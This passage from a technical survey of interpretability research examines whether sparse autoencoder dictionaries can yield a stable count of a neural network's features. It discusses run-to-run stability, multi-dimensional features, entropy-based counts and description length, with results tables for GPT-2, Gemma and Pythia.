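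Together, however, the unstable entries span a region of activation space that is similar from run to run, although each run divides it differently, so they shouldn't be discarded as noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, of which 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 independent features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, so counting stable entries would give about 80. Even with a perfect list of all 100, removing duplicates would leave at most seven of the 20, because a plane has room for only seven directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.7.

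When Gerasimov and colleagues lengthened training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

In an October 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary can rebuild activations accurately long before its entries stabilize. They compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active entries across a whole batch of tokens.

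| Training tokens | Entries shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Entries shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's. A plateau in the error is therefore weak evidence that the list of features is complete. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such lists converge as the data grow, but only under conditions that include there being only one best set of features for the loss. If several dictionaries do equally well, more data won't determine which one is learned.

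The cut-off for a match also affects every count. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, two matched entries in Gemma had an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, yet one responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Leask and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.4 for dictionaries of the same model, so some entries they classed as familiar may have been new.

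### Features that take up several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder gives each entry a single direction, which fits some features poorly. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found that a group of dictionary entries in GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. The position on the circle is one property of the input, but representing it takes two dimensions.

Suppose the activations are (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ is equally likely to take any value. A dictionary that can use only one entry at a time has to approximate the circle with separate directions, each counted as a feature.

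| Entries spaced evenly around the circle | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

If only one dictionary entry can be active at a time, each doubling of the number of entries representing a circle cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding entries can always reduce the error even though the circle is only one feature. The entries' directions are arbitrary, since rotating them all together leaves the error unchanged. If two entries could be active at once, four would be enough to rebuild the circle exactly. The number of entries used for the circle therefore depends on the sparsity setting as well as the dictionary size.

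One response is to build the dictionary from subspaces. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group the dictionary's entries into blocks, and the entries in each block switch on or off together. The sparsity rule limits the number of active blocks but lets activations take any position within each one. On artificial data built from known curved shapes, this method recovered the shapes much more accurately than a sparse autoencoder did.

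In the image model InceptionV1, a single block represented the orientation of curves, which earlier researchers had found scattered over many neurons and dictionary entries. Some dimensions of the block varied with the angle over a full 360°, while others repeated every 180° or less. This counts as one feature if the unit is the block or the angle, several if it is the repeating pattern, and more if it is the dimension.

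Fel, Kowal and Byun also measured the effective number of dimensions in each of 32,000 blocks trained on the image model DINOv3. Blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, but most used between two and four. This is good evidence that single directions are the wrong unit for many visual features. It doesn't show how many features the model has in total, because the researchers chose the number of blocks. Language models may also differ from image models.

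In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) let the data determine the number of subspaces. They start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the subject of a sentence can be Alice or Bob but not both, so "Alice" and "Bob" are two values of one variable. If each variable has its own subspace, the activations in that subspace should form tight groups, one for each value. A subspace that mixes two variables contains all the combinations of their values, so its points are more spread out.

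One method rotates the activation space, divides it into small perpendicular subspaces, and adjusts the rotation to bring each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. It then merges any two subspaces whose contents depend strongly on each other. In an artificial network with 40 features in two groups, the method correctly found two subspaces. The number of features in this network is therefore 2 if we count each group as one variable, or 40 if we count the variables' values.

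In GPT-2, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information at a time, such as the previous token, and tested whether a single subspace carried its effect. On a scale where 1 means complete concentration in one subspace, their subspaces averaged 0.71 and random ones averaged 0.21. The subspaces seem to correspond to something the network uses, but their number depends on how much dependence the researcher allows between two subspaces before merging them. There also can't be more subspaces than dimensions, because the subspaces are perpendicular.

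Even two ordinary entries can be parts of one larger unit. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found entries pointing in opposite directions that were two ends of one scale. A simple count would treat them as two features. They also propose, as a working hypothesis, that the network represents a concept as a region instead of a direction, with the region surrounding typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals. If so, one could count either the examples or the groups they belong to.

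### Effective counts and description length

Another approach is to give less weight to entries that contribute little. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines an effective number of features using entropy:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activity in the dictionary. If 1,000 entries have equal shares, F is 1,000. If 50 of them account for 98% of the activity and the other 950 for the remaining 2%, F is about 58. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures how far the layer compresses its features. A value above 1 means that some features have to share dimensions.

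F is less sensitive to the long tail of rare entries than a plain count of entries, but it is still affected by splitting. If every entry splits into two equally active halves, F doubles. F also gives almost no weight to a rare feature, which could be the one a safety researcher wants to find. It is better suited to comparing layers or networks with the same type of dictionary than to counting features.

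One way to choose the dictionary size is to minimize description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations by naming the active entries, giving their values and sending the remaining error. A larger dictionary reduces the error but requires more bits to name each active entry, so the total should be lowest at some intermediate size. Fel, Kowal and Byun found that their blocks gave a shorter description than ordinary entries.

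A rough calculation with the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues illustrates such an estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and spread evenly over n dimensions, reducing the average squared error from e₁ to e₂ saves (n/2) log₂(e₁/e₂) bits per token. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to encode the entries' values and the dictionary itself.

| Change in width | Change in error | Extra bits for naming | Bits saved, n = 768 | Bits saved, n = 400 |
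|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 to 1,536 | 2.72 to 2.22 | 58 | 113 | 59 |
| 1,536 to 3,072 | 2.22 to 1.89 | 58 | 89 | 46 |
| 3,072 to 6,144 | 1.89 to 1.63 | 52 | 82 | 43 |
| 6,144 to 12,288 | 1.63 to 1.46 | 45 | 61 | 32 |
| 12,288 to 24,576 | 1.46 to 1.33 | 35 | 52 | 27 |
| 24,576 to 49,152 | 1.33 to 1.21 | 38 | 52 | 27 |
| 49,152 to 98,304 | 1.21 to 1.14 | 59 | 33 | 17 |

The best of these widths is 49,152 if the errors fill all 768 dimensions, but 1,536 if they fill only 400. Because this assumption about the leftover error changes the answer by a factor of 32, description length seems more useful for comparing two kinds of dictionary on the same data than for estimating the total number of features.

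### Does the count level off?

Gerasimov and colleagues report the share of stable entries at three widths, which is enough to carry out part of the procedure above. Multiplying each share by its width gives the approximate number of stable entries.

| Model and layer | 16,384 entries | 32,768 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 11,200 | 20,600 | 33,400 |
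| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 6,900 | 18,300 | 41,500 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |

In GPT-2, the number of stable entries almost doubles each time the dictionary doubles in size. Growth is slower in Gemma, but the second doubling still adds more stable entries than the first. Only layer 7 of Pythia shows something close to a plateau, and there the unstable share jumps from 10% to 47% at the largest width. The dictionary may have run out of reproducible features, or training may have worked badly at that size. Layer 4 of the same model shows no such plateau, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

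These figures also don't show how many of the additional stable entries are new. A split or a combination can reappear in every run if it consistently lowers the loss, so an entry that reappears isn't necessarily a basic unit.

The number of stable entries varies even at a fixed dictionary width. For layer 7 of GPT-2, 50% to 81% of a dictionary's 16,384 entries were stable (about 8,200 to 13,300), depending on the sparsity rule and setting. The most stable dictionary also explained the least variance. Gerasimov and colleagues combined stability with good reconstruction by building a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often across runs and training it briefly, but they fixed its size at 16,384 as well.

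None of these methods yields a stable total, and the 2026 results give little reason to expect one from larger dictionaries alone. Comparisons that use the same method throughout are more reliable. For example, with 16,384 entries, the stable share in GPT-2 rises from 34% at layer 4 to 48% at layer 10. This indicates how reproducibly a dictionary describes each layer, regardless of the true number of features.
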